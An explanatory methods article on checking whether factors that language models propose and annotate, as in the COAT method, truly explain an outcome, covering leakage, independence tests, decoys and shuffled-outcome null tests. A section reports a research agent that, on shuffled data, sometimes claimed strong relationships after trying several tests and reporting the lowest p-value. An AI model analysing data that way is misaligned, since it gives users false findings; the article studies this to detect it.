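This test needs no ground truth, because a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. However, some of the contradictions may come from the scoring rule and not from the model. When a model rates both general statements equally strongly, the rule records no causal link, yet two variables can cause each other. For example, poor health can reduce income, and low income can harm health. The models are also old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

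The larger problem is that a model can be consistent without being correct. In a second experiment, Sng and colleagues gave the models a text that stated the direction of every link in the graph. The contradiction rate fell from 50% to 13.9%. But the researchers had written the text themselves as a stand-in for a true graph, and they did not claim that its links were correct. The models became more consistent because they had an answer to repeat. A common belief from the training data could have the same effect, so a false factor from prior knowledge may pass this test easily.

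To apply this idea to a proposed factor, an evaluator can give the model the same reviews in separate sessions and ask whether stronger aroma goes with higher ratings, whether it goes with lower ratings, and whether aroma makes no difference. If the model answers yes to all three, it is agreeing with the question, and its support for the factor is very weak evidence. If it consistently answers that stronger aroma goes with higher ratings, the evaluator can compare that answer with the annotated reviews. If the annotations show the opposite, either they are wrong or the model's answer is based on apples in general rather than on these reviews.

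## Measuring each proposed factor and testing it against the data

Testing whether aroma explains the ratings requires an aroma value for every review. In COAT the annotator supplies these values, and they need checking before the statistical test, which assumes they are correct. If the annotator let the rating influence the values, the test will find a strong association where none exists, and collecting more reviews will only make the false result look more certain.

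### Checking the annotator by hand

A person labels a random sample of the reviews using the same written criteria, without seeing the ratings or the annotator's values. Most evaluators then report overall agreement, which can hide the errors that matter most.

Suppose 20% of high-rated reviews and 20% of low-rated reviews praise the aroma, so aroma doesn't explain the rating. The annotator's only error is that it mistakes general enthusiasm for praise of the aroma in 10% of the high-rated reviews that don't praise it. If half the reviews have high ratings, the annotator is right 96% of the time. But it labels 28% of high-rated reviews and 20% of low-rated ones as praising the aroma. With 500 reviews in each group, the p-value is 0.003, meaning that a gap this large would appear about three times in a thousand if the annotated values had no link to the rating. This problem is called leakage,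 because information about the outcome has entered the factor's values.

The hand check should compare error rates between outcome groups, which takes more labels than people tend to expect. With 50 hand-labelled reviews from each group, the evaluator would typically find four false positives among the high-rated reviews and none among the low-rated ones, which is weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.12). With 100 from each group, the evaluator would typically find eight false positives among the high-rated reviews and still none among the low-rated ones (p = 0.007).

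### Hiding the outcome from the annotator

COAT's annotation prompt includes the review and the criteria for a factor, and asks for the factor's value. It leaves out the score, as any such prompt should, but with text this only partly helps because the review usually reveals whether the score is high or low. For example, one of the published apple reviews with a score of −3 ends by warning sellers that the fruit will probably lose them money, so an annotator can tell that the score is low without seeing it.

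An evaluator can delete star ratings and closing verdicts before annotation. The evaluator can also require the annotator to quote the words that justify each nonzero value, and discard values with no relevant quotation. A more direct test is to remove the sentences about aroma from some reviews and annotate them again. Every value should then be 0, and any nonzero value must come from something else in the text.

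Repeating the annotation is cheap. Liu and colleagues estimate that annotating 1,000 samples of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) with GPT-4o-mini costs about 15 cents per factor.

### COAT's brain-tumour criteria

The outcome can also leak in through the criteria, because the proposer writes them after seeing samples grouped by outcome. A clear example is COAT's brain-tumour study, which used 60 MRI scans with the diagnosis as the outcome. There were 20 scans each of glioma (a tumour of the brain's supporting cells), meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and no tumour. A vision version of GPT-4 proposed factors and then gave all 60 scans a value on each. COAT kept two factors, contrast enhancement (how tissue brightens after an injected dye) and mass effect (how far a growth pushes the surrounding brain aside).

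The criteria for contrast enhancement assign 1 to "strong, uniform enhancement typical of a meningioma", −1 to uneven enhancement "typical of a glioma", and 0 to scans with no abnormal enhancement or no mass. The three values therefore correspond to the three diagnoses, and an annotator that recognises a glioma from its position can enter −1 without judging the enhancement. The criteria for mass effect have a milder form of the same flaw, since they mention which tumour usually displaces more tissue.

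Testing each factor with the other held fixed doesn't help. If both sets of values are imperfect records of the model's own guess at the diagnosis, each corrects some of the other's errors, so each adds information about the outcome and both factors pass the test.

Radiologists use both factors as signs, and Liu and colleagues found medical papers supporting them, so they may well be true. But the statistical result adds almost no further evidence, because the annotator could have produced the same values from scans in which the enhancement didn't differ.

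To fix this, the criteria can describe only what is visible: 1 if the bright area is even throughout, −1 if it is patchy or has a dark centre, and 0 if nothing brightens. If the association drops sharply when the data are annotated again, it depended on the old criteria mentioning the diagnosis. Evaluators can catch most cases earlier by searching all criteria for the names of the outcome's values and for phrases such as "typical of". COAT's standard prompt is a request for factors that help to distinguish the groups, which may encourage such wording.

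### What COAT reports about its annotators

COAT's guarantees assume that annotation preserves every independence between the true factors, which Liu and colleagues summarise as accurate annotation with independent noise. They checked this assumption on the apple data, where the true values are known. They chart the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but describe it without numbers. They report that both models annotate subjective attributes well and that their performance on preferences is "still relatively high".

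They also tested whether the annotation errors are independent of the annotated factors and of each other.

| Annotator | Errors against annotated factors | Errors against other errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | p = 0.9997 | p = 0.9962 |
| GPT-3.5 | p = 0.0325 | p = 0.9962 |

The first GPT-3.5 result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the models introduce no new confounders (hidden common causes). When COAT tests factors, it treats any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of dependence, and by the same rule GPT-3.5's errors depend on the annotated values.

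Three of the four p-values are above 0.99, so the test probably rejects too rarely. When a test is well calibrated and the data are independent, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three out of four this high would be very unusual. This makes the GPT-4 results less reassuring, because a high p-value supports independence only if the test could have detected dependence. It also makes the GPT-3.5 result harder to dismiss, even though at least one of four tests falls below 0.05 by luck about 19% of the time. That would be a fair objection if the low p-value were being used to prove dependence, but here the tests are meant to support a claim of independence.

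Neither test compares the errors with the score, which is the comparison that would reveal leakage.

### How often annotation errors change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared conclusions drawn from human labels with those drawn from model labels. They took 37 human-labelled annotation tasks from published social science and had 18 language models label the same texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B", once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

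Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models and about half with the smallest. This error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect, and random conclusions would be wrong 62.5% of the time on the same measure. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Error rates approached 70% when the result from human labels was close to the 0.05 threshold.

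Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. The human-label result is also an estimate from a sample, so a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as an error even though the evidence has barely changed. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But Baumann and colleagues had removed the ambiguous texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. They also found that a model's labelling accuracy explained little of the variation in risk, as one would expect if the damage depends on which texts the model mislabels.

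Prompt wording accounted for even less, under 1% of the explained variance. But someone free to choose among the models and prompts could still pick results that gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. For factor discovery, this means fixing the annotator and its prompt before looking at any association with the outcome.

### Correcting the estimate with human labels

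Design-based supervised learning, one of the corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested, keeps the model's labels for the whole dataset and uses a hand-labelled sample to remove their average error. Each text has a known chance π of entering the hand-labelled sample. For the texts in that sample,

corrected value = model's value + (human value − model's value) / π

All other texts keep the model's value. In the aroma example, the annotator marks 140 of the 500 high-rated reviews as praising the aroma. A person labels a random sample of 100 of the 500, so π is 0.2, and finds eight false positives. Dividing by 0.2 makes each false positive count five times, so the correction subtracts 40 and leaves 100 reviews, or 20%. The rate in the low-rated group is also 20%, so the false association disappears.

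The 20% estimate is less certain than it would be if a person had labelled all 500 reviews. Its standard error is about 0.03, compared with 0.018 for full human labelling and 0.04 if the evaluator used only the 100 human labels. The method also requires a known π and correct human labels. Someone who hand-checks whichever reviews look odd, without recording how likely each was to be picked, can't use it.

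In the experiments, this method and a related one brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Someone checking for spurious factors will usually accept more missed effects in exchange for fewer false positives. But a factor that loses its association after correction may still be true, so the evaluator should report it as unsupported.

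These figures apply to comparisons of an annotated label between groups, such as aroma between high and low ratings. Correcting a factor that the analysis holds fixed while testing another requires a more general version of the method.

### The conditional independence test

Once the values are sound, the next step is to test whether a candidate factor W adds information about the outcome Y beyond what the factors already kept, M, provide. COAT runs a causal discovery algorithm called FCI, which removes links between variables it finds independent. The independence test is the Fisher z-test with a threshold of 0.05.

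1. Compute the partial correlation r between W and Y, which is the correlation between the parts of each that the factors in M don't predict.
2. Convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a nearly normal distribution.
3. Multiply z by √(n − |M| − 3), where n is the number of samples and |M| is the number of factors in M. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, W counts as adding information.

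With a single factor in M, the partial correlation is

r = (r_WY − r_WM × r_YM) / √((1 − r_WM²)(1 − r_YM²))

Say juiciness correlates 0.42 with the score, taste correlates 0.6 with it, and the two factors correlate 0.7 with each other. The numerator is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.6, which is zero. Juiciness is redundant once taste is known, so the test will drop it 95% of the time.

Controlling for taste only works if the values for taste are accurate. Suppose the annotator labels taste correctly in 87% of reviews and its errors are random. If the three values −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, the annotated taste correlates about 0.8 with the true taste. Its correlation with the score drops from 0.6 to 0.48, and its correlation with juiciness drops from 0.7 to 0.56. The partial correlation of juiciness with the score is now 0.21, so juiciness passes the test about 84% of the time with 200 reviews and almost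 always with 1,000.

These errors break the assumption that annotation preserves independence, even though they are fully independent and involve no leakage. COAT seldom kept juiciness on the apple data, which suggests that its annotations there were good, as they should be when the writer stated each attribute plainly. On real reviews, the factors that the analysis holds fixed need the most careful annotation, because errors in them let redundant factors pass the test. Averaging several separate annotations of taste would reduce random error, but not a mistake that every annotation repeats.

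The Fisher z-test also assumes roughly normal variables and straight-line relationships, while COAT's factors take only three values. This mismatch is usually tolerable for ordered outcomes such as star ratings, but the test is a poor fit for the brain scans because diagnoses have no natural order. A factor that is −1 for glioma, 0 for no tumour and 1 for meningioma identifies the diagnosis perfectly. Its correlation with the outcome is 1 if the analyst numbers the diagnoses in that order, but 0.5 if "no tumour" comes last. The result of a test designed for categories doesn't depend on the numbering.

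### How many samples the test needs

Liu and colleagues derive the required sample size in the extended version of their paper. If the true partial correlation is ρ, the converted value z is centred on ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with a variance of 1 / (n − |M| − 3). The test detects the factor when z lands far enough from zero. Asking for this to happen with probability 1 − β and solving for n gives

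n ≥ 4 (z₁₋α⁄₂ + z₁₋β)² / [ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))]² + |M| + 3

Here α is the significance threshold and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a true factor. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two z terms are 1.96 and 0.84. The table shows the formula's results for several strengths of association and the power that the two COAT datasets would have.

| True partial correlation | Samples needed (five factors in M) | Power with 60 scans (one factor in M) | Power with 200 reviews (four factors in M) |
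|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 788 | 11% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 199 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 64% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 52 | 89% | over 99% |

With 60 scans and one factor held fixed, the smallest partial correlation that the test detects 80% of the time is about 0.36. The brain-tumour study could have missed most weaker factors, so the survival of only two is weak evidence against the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the small sample to the model's cost at the time, which is no longer much of an obstacle.

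Each extra factor in M requires only one more sample in this formula because the test assumes linear effects. If aroma matters only when the taste is good, the test may miss its effect. Finding such patterns means splitting the data by combinations of factor values, and five factors with three values each produce 243 combinations, more than the number of apple reviews.

A larger sample raises the chance of keeping a true factor, but the chance of accepting a useless one stays at α.

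### Testing many factors

A language model can propose factors far faster than a person can, and each test is another chance to accept a useless one. With 20 useless factors and a 5% threshold, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. The chance can be lower in COAT because FCI tests a link several times, holding different sets of factors fixed, and removes the link the first time it finds no dependence. But COAT can also retest factors that failed in earlier rounds, which raises the chance.

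The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 factors, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0025, which keeps the chance of accepting any spurious factor at or below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes true factors harder to detect, so detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 takes 372 samples instead of 199.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false factors among those accepted, which is close to what precision measures. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The evaluator then accepts every factor up to the last one that meets its threshold. Suppose the six smallest of 20 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009, 0.03 and 0.045. Without correction, all six pass. Benjamini–Hochberg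 keeps the first four and Bonferroni the first two. The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related.

The number of tests has to include every factor anyone tested, even those from earlier rounds and abandoned prompts. Someone who tries five prompts, tests ten factors from each and reports only the best prompt has run 50 tests.

E-values are an alternative when the number of tests isn't known in advance. POPPER, a 2025 system in which language-model agents design and run tests to refute a hypothesis, uses them to combine its evidence. A standard conversion turns a p-value into the e-value 1 / (2√p), so p = 0.01 becomes 5 and p = 0.04 becomes 2.5. The evaluator multiplies the e-values from successive tests of the same hypothesis and accepts it if the product reaches 20. If the hypothesis has no support, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching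 20, however many tests are run. Each test must remain valid given the results before it, which normally requires new data. COAT's rounds reuse the same samples, so multiplying e-values from them would not be valid.

### Keeping some data from the proposer

These thresholds assume that the evaluator chose the factor without looking at the data used to test it. A proposer violates this assumption because it reads samples grouped by outcome and suggests whatever separates the groups.

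A useless factor is more likely to pass a test that includes the samples the model used to propose it. Suppose the outcome and the factor each take two equally common values, and the model proposes the factor because it matches the outcome in all nine samples it was shown. If a test on 200 samples includes those nine, the factor passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If the test has only 60 samples, the factor passes about 19% of the time.

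Leaving the nine samples out of the test fixes this only for a single round, because COAT then uses the whole dataset to decide which samples the current factors explain badly, and the next proposals depend on that choice. A cleaner design holds out some data before the first round, freezes the factors and their criteria before the final test, and runs that test once. If someone rewrites a criterion after seeing the result, the data no longer count as held-out.

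Splitting the data reduces the final test's statistical power. If half of the 200 apple reviews are held out, the smallest partial correlation the test can reliably detect rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Collecting new samples is better than splitting when they are easy to collect.

### Selection frequency under resampling

The extended version of COAT can quantify the uncertainty about each factor. It draws B random resamples of the annotated data, repeats the search for the Markov blanket in each, and records how often each factor is selected. It keeps only factors whose selection frequency is at least τ. On the apple data, Liu and colleagues used 16 resamples, each half the size of the dataset, with τ = 0.8, so a factor had to be selected in at least 13 of the 16. The procedure makes no further calls to a language model.

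Requiring a factor to pass in 80% of half-size samples is much stricter than it looks. Halving the sample weakens the evidence for every association, so a factor that just reaches p = 0.05 in the full data would pass in only about a fifth of the half-size samples. If the samples are drawn without repeats and one test decides each selection, a factor needs a full-data p-value of about 0.0003 to pass in 80% of them. With 200 reviews, a true factor then needs a partial correlation of about 0.31 to have an 80% chance of being kept.

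The idea comes from stability selection, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010 together with a limit on errors. If there are p candidates (p is a count here) and each half-size sample selects q of them on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2τ − 1) × p)

Liu and colleagues use the selection frequency as a measure of uncertainty and don't state this limit. The limit would be nearly useless for a typical COAT run. With ten candidates, four selected per sample and τ = 0.8, it is 16 / (0.6 × 10), or 2.7 false factors, when the run keeps only about four. With 100 candidates, it drops to 0.27.

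Adding 90 silly candidates to reach that figure would be invalid, because the limit holds only if the threshold is above 0.5, the method does no worse than random guessing, and every false candidate is equally likely to be selected. A proposer's list fails the last condition, since juiciness is far more likely to be selected than colour. The candidates should also be fixed before anyone looks at the data, and they aren't if the proposer reads samples.

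Resampling can reveal a factor that depends on a few unusual reviews, but it can't reveal leakage or a bad criterion, because every resample draws on the same annotations. For that reason, contrast enhancement might well be selected in all 16 resamples of the brain scans.

### Holding known influences fixed

An association can be real, accurately measured and stable, and still come from a factor the language model did not propose. Suppose half the apple reviews come from a farm shop and half from a supermarket. Reviewers mention good packaging in 60% of the farm shop's reviews and 20% of the supermarket's, and the farm shop's ratings are one star higher on average. Within each shop, mentions of good packaging are unrelated to the rating. If ratings within each shop have a standard deviation of one star, the correlation between packaging mentions and ratings across all reviews is still 0.18,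 and with 200 reviews the p-value is about 0.01.

The remedy is to compare reviews within each shop. In COAT's test, the evaluator can do this by always including the shop among the factors in M. Xu and colleagues developed this idea for HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method by Movva and colleagues that reverses COAT's order. HypotheSAEs first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text by a few active features from a large fixed set. Lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model reads texts in which a chosen feature is strong and texts in which it is absent, and describes how they differ.

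This order helps catch spurious factors. The full list of features exists before selection starts, so the number of candidates is known, and no language model assigns the values that the lasso uses. But the description of a real feature can still be wrong. For example, a feature that tracks general enthusiasm might be described as "praises the aroma". The description therefore needs its own test, with fresh annotations on held-out texts.

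Because the features are fixed, a researcher can include known influences, or covariates, in the selection step. Xu and colleagues tried two ways. The first subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcome, leaving only differences within groups. In the packaging example, this removes the association completely. This method also gives small groups extra weight. The second adds terms that let a feature's effect differ from group to group.

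The two methods suit different problems. The first, which nearly matched the oracle on the paired collections of Congress bills, needs the extra weights. Without them, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.52 when the relevant theme was rarest. The second method did no better there than the ordinary lasso. In another experiment, the differences between the two collections reversed direction between bills from before and after 2011, so they cancelled out in the pooled data. The second method then scored 0.60, against 0.48 for the lasso and 0.45 for the first method. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies should check the association separately in each group before choosing a method.

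When the researchers asked a language model to propose differences directly, labelling each sample text with its covariate values left the scores about the same, far below those of the statistical methods.

Either method can adjust only for the covariates that the researcher names and measures properly. If the reviews don't record the shop, packaging will pass the test. If the groups are very fine, each will contain too few texts to compare. Adjusting for the wrong covariate can also create a false association. In the apple graph, nutrition value and the score are unrelated causes of market potential. Among apples with the same market potential, those with a low score tend to have high nutrition value, because something has to offset the low score. A researcher who routinely controlled for market potential would find that nutrition value appears to explain the score. Covariates should therefore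 be determined before the outcome, as the shop and the date of purchase are.

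## Adding false factors on purpose and running the method on noise

Holding the shop fixed only helps if someone thought of the shop and recorded it. An evaluator who can't list every source of error can still create false factors and measure how often the method accepts them. The evaluator can make up a factor that is certainly false, or break the link between reviews and ratings so that every factor is false.

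| Control | What the evaluator does | What a sound method does | What failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy factors | Adds false factors to the proposer's list | Accepts them no more often than its threshold allows | An annotator that reads the outcome into the values, or a test that is too lenient |
| Shuffled outcome | Deals the real ratings out to the reviews at random and reruns the method | Keeps almost nothing | Too many candidates for the threshold, or ratings that reach the annotator |
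| Noise outcome | Replaces the ratings with generated random values | Keeps almost nothing | A test that mistakes trends or other structure for an association |
| No data | Asks the proposer for factors without showing it any samples | Proposes some factors from the data that it doesn't propose without them | Proposals that come from prior knowledge |

### Negative controls and decoy proteins

Epidemiologists have long used questions with known answers to check their methods. *Method Validity*, a chapter by the health-data research network OHDSI, defines a negative control as an exposure and an outcome that researchers believe have no causal link. In 2010, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen recommended using such controls to detect confounding by hidden common causes.

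*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example in which older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often during the flu season than unvaccinated people. But the association was almost the same before the season began, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from differences in health between the two groups.

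The calculation comes from protein research, where software identifies the proteins in a sample by matching measured spectra against a database of known sequences. Most search engines return a match even when the database holds no correct one. *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (Elias and Gygi, 2007) addresses this problem. Researchers add reversed or shuffled sequences to the database, assume that these don't exist in nature, and count how many the search accepts. Similarly, a language model will name some factors whatever data it receives.

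### A decoy calculation

Suppose the proposer suggests 30 factors for the apple ratings, and the evaluator adds 20 decoys in the same format. All 50 go through the same annotator and statistical test. Twelve of the 30 proposals and 2 of the 20 decoys pass.

Decoys pass 10% of the time. If false proposals pass at the same rate, 30 false proposals would produce about 3 accepted factors, so up to about 3 of the 12 accepted factors may be false.

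That ceiling is slightly too high because it treats all 30 proposals as false. If 10 were true and all passed, and the other 20 were false and passed 10% of the time, the expected number of passes would be 12. With more than 20 false proposals, there wouldn't be enough true ones to reach 12, so the expected number of false factors among those that pass is at most 2. *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* makes the same kind of adjustment, multiplying the ratio of decoys to targets by the estimated share of targets that are incorrect.

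*False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* gives a more cautious formula. With D accepted decoys and T accepted targets,

false share = (D + 1) / T × scaling factor

The scaling factor, here 30/20, corrects for the difference in size between the two lists. The estimate is 3/12 × 1.5 = 0.375, or 4.5 of the 12 factors. The added 1 keeps the estimate from being zero when no decoy passes.

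Caution is necessary with only 20 decoys because two acceptances are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true acceptance rate from 1% to 32%. At 32%, nine of the 12 factors could be false. If 20 of 200 decoys passed, the range would narrow to 6% to 15%, or roughly two to five false factors. At the annotation price that Liu and colleagues quote, testing 200 decoys on 200 reviews would cost about $6.

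Putting 200 decoys into one COAT run isn't practical because the running time of its causal discovery algorithm grows exponentially with the number of factors. The evaluator can instead test each decoy separately while holding the kept factors fixed, as long as the real proposals go through the same test.

### Decoys that resemble the real errors

This arithmetic assumes that decoys pass as often as the proposer's own false factors. For proteins, *False discovery rates in spectral identification* states the condition that decoy matches should have scores distributed like those of false target matches, so the decoy sequences should keep the composition of the real ones. Lee, Park and Kim (2021) report in *Comparison of false-discovery rates of various decoy databases* that the estimated error rate can be too high or too low depending on how researchers build the decoys.

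"Battery life" would be a useless decoy for apple reviews, because the annotator would give every review a 0 and a factor that never varies can't correlate with anything. Twenty decoys like that would all fail, however poor the method. If plausible false factors pass 20% of the time, the simple ceiling should be 6 false factors among the 12, but these decoys would put it at zero.

A similar problem affects *When AI Does Science* (2025), which audited the autonomous research system KOSMOS in radiation biology. The audit compared KOSMOS's claims with results from randomly chosen sets of genes, and judged one claim well supported, one plausible and one false. The paper acknowledges that random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same biological pathway are not independent. A claim about a real pathway may score better than random sets just because the pathway's genes vary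 together.

More plausible decoys create the opposite problem, because they may be true. Colour, for example, might well affect how people rate real apples. If the decoy list includes true factors, the method will look worse than it is when it accepts them.

The evaluator can create a false factor by adding a remark about the sticker on the apple to a randomly chosen half of the reviews. A coin toss decides whether each remark says that the sticker peeled off cleanly or left glue behind. This factor varies and the annotator has to read the text to assign its value, but random assignment makes it independent of the rating. The correct value is 0 for reviews without the remark. If the annotator marks enthusiastic reviews as praising a sticker they never mention, the tone of the review is affecting the values. Using several such remarks on different subjects gives a better estimate than using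 one.

An easier way to make a decoy is to shuffle a real factor's annotated values among the reviews. The decoy then has a realistic mix of values, but it tests only the statistical step, because shuffling breaks every link between the values and the reviews, including any that came from the annotator's errors. If a decoy has a name and criteria, you can also include it in later literature searches and expert ratings.

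### COAT's injected factors

In the extended version of their paper, Liu and colleagues made a factor known to be wrong the only proposal in COAT's first round on the apple data, then let the method continue. In one set of runs this factor was juiciness, the benchmark's redundant factor, and in the other it was colour, which the reviews hardly mention. The table shows average counts per run.

| Injected factor | Round | Injected factor kept | All wrong factors kept | True factors kept (of 5) |
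|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juiciness | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Juiciness | 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| Juiciness | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.60 |
| Juiciness | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour | 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Colour | 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| Colour | 4 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 4.00 |

COAT rejected colour in the first round of every run. This was an easy test, because any review that doesn't mention colour gets a 0 under the criteria, so nearly all the values were probably the same. The rejection is still mild evidence that the annotator did not score highly rated apples as attractively coloured when their reviews didn't mention colour.

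Juiciness was a better decoy. Keeping it at first was correct, because it was associated with the score and no other factor accounted for the association. COAT dropped it in the second round, when the proposer had found an average of 3.20 true factors. An early mistake can therefore be corrected, but only if the proposer finds the factors that make juiciness redundant. If the proposer had missed taste, COAT might have kept juiciness.

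Liu and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but the averages and standard deviations are consistent with five for each injected factor. Five rejections out of five are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 45%. A method with a 20% chance of accepting colour in each run would still reject it in all five about a third of the time. The five runs also share the same reviews and criteria, so they are closer to one test of the annotation than to five independent tests.

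After four rounds, the colour runs still had an average of 0.40 wrong factors, which is consistent with one wrong factor in two of the five runs. Colour was already gone, so these were the proposer's own mistakes. The published counts combine redundant and unexpected factors, so they don't show whether the remaining wrong factor was juiciness again or something unrelated to the score. The average number of wrong factors didn't fall between the third and fourth rounds, although Liu and colleagues credit the feedback loop with making COAT robust to wrong proposals.

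In those runs, COAT kept on average 4.00 true factors and 0.40 false ones, so about 9% of the factors it kept were false. Estimating that share from the colour decoy would have given zero.

### Shuffling the outcome

An evaluator can also make all the factors false by shuffling the ratings among the reviews. The method then runs from the beginning, so the proposer reads samples grouped by the shuffled ratings.

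Suppose COAT keeps six factors for 200 real apple reviews, and the evaluator then does 20 shuffled runs. Eleven runs keep no factors, six keep one, two keep two, and one keeps three. That makes 13 false factors, or 0.65 per run. If the real run also kept about 0.65 false factors, roughly 11% of its six would be false. With ten candidates per run and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.5 false factors per run, so an average of 0.65 is not worrying, but an average of three would be, because half of the six factors could then be noise.

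The shuffles also give a p-value for the whole run. None of the 20 shuffles kept six or more factors, so p = (0 + 1) / (20 + 1), or 0.048. This is evidence that something in the reviews is related to the ratings, which most people would already expect.

To judge individual factors, the evaluator records the strongest association that any factor reached in each shuffled run. Suppose the largest of these 20 values is a partial correlation of 0.22. In the real run, taste has 0.45, aroma 0.31, size 0.27, freshness 0.24, price 0.19 and packaging 0.16. All six pass COAT's usual threshold, but price and packaging fall below the 0.22 reached on shuffled data. The other four exceed all 20 values, so each has a p-value of 0.048, which already accounts for the number of candidates. This is the smallest p-value that 20 shuffles can give, so a stricter threshold requires more shuffles.

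Shuffling only the ratings in the final test, while keeping the factors and annotations from the real run, leaves out the proposer's search for differences between the groups. That search is one of the main ways that noise gets in. The shortcut does save money, since even thousands of shuffles cost almost nothing.

Finding no false associations in shuffled runs doesn't rule out leakage. In the earlier aroma example, the annotator's errors matter because they fall on high-rated reviews. Shuffling the ratings breaks that link, so the false association disappears from the shuffled run but remains in the real one. The brain-tumour criteria that mention the diagnosis would pass the test for the same reason. Shuffling does expose leakage if the annotator can see the rating, which it shouldn't, because the shuffled rating then directly influences the values it assigns.

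Detecting a factor that only reflects hidden group differences requires shuffling the ratings within each group. In the earlier example of the farm shop and the supermarket, packaging correlated with the rating only because the two shops differed in both. Shuffling all the ratings together would remove this correlation, but shuffling within each shop preserves it, so packaging would keep appearing in the null runs and the evaluator would know that the shop explains it.

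The flu study also suggests that an evaluator can detect leakage by testing a factor against an outcome that is subject to the same bias but that the factor can't affect. If the same people have also reviewed toasters, the evaluator can test whether the aroma values from their apple reviews predict their toaster ratings. Since an apple's aroma can't affect a toaster's quality, an association would suggest that generous or enthusiastic reviewers get higher aroma values.

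*Negative controls* warns that a control can fail because of measurement error rather than confounding, and can pass because two biases cancel out. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to define the source and expected direction of the bias in advance, which makes a result harder to explain away.

### Research agents that find relationships in shuffled data

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran null tests on GPT-5.2-Codex, an agent that writes and runs its own analyses. They gave it 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For the null runs, they shuffled every column independently, which removed any relationships between columns. They did 100 null runs and 100 runs on the original data for each dataset.

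The overlap in the table measures how much the two sets of answers coincide, from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones.

| Question | Mean answer, shuffled data | Mean answer, original data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.00 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.10 |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.28 |
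| Does children's use of social information vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.84 |

The agent mostly answered no on shuffled data, with averages between 7 and 32 across the 11 datasets. But in some null runs it reported a strong relationship. When Rewolinski and colleagues read those analyses, they found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that the same behaviour can happen on a larger scale, because an agent with no access to new experiments can quickly try many ways of preparing and testing the same data.

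Rewolinski and colleagues trust a yes only if the average answer on the original data is significantly above 50 and the overlap is below 0.2. Five of the 11 datasets met both conditions. The school dataset failed only the overlap condition, and the team concludes that the agent's yes may not be grounded in the data. That seems too harsh, because the null answers averaged 17 with a standard deviation of 11, so noise rarely produced a yes. The overlap probably arose because many runs on the original data answered no. The agent was inconsistent about a relationship that may be real, rather than prone to finding one in noise.

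This kind of inconsistency affects how many runs a null test needs. For eight datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same classification as all 100. For the school data, samples of fewer than about 50 runs matched the full result less than half the time, and the mortgage data needed close to 100 runs.

A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated too weakly with the real proportions to replace running the repetitions. The correlation was 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

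The agent's error rate shouldn't be taken as a guide to COAT's. The agent had one question to answer in each dataset, while a proposer chooses its own factors and so has more chances to find a pattern in noise. For factor discovery, shuffling only the outcome is also better than shuffling every column, because the latter breaks the relationships between factors too and makes the null data less like the real data.

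### An outcome made of noise

Liu and colleagues ran a noise test on COAT-PAG, a version of COAT that starts from numerical variables and searches the text for related factors. They generated the starting variables at random, without using the text. One setup had two correlated noise variables, and the other had three, with one depending on the other two. They paired each setup with each of five sets of apple reviews. In all ten settings, COAT-PAG rejected every factor the proposer took from the text.

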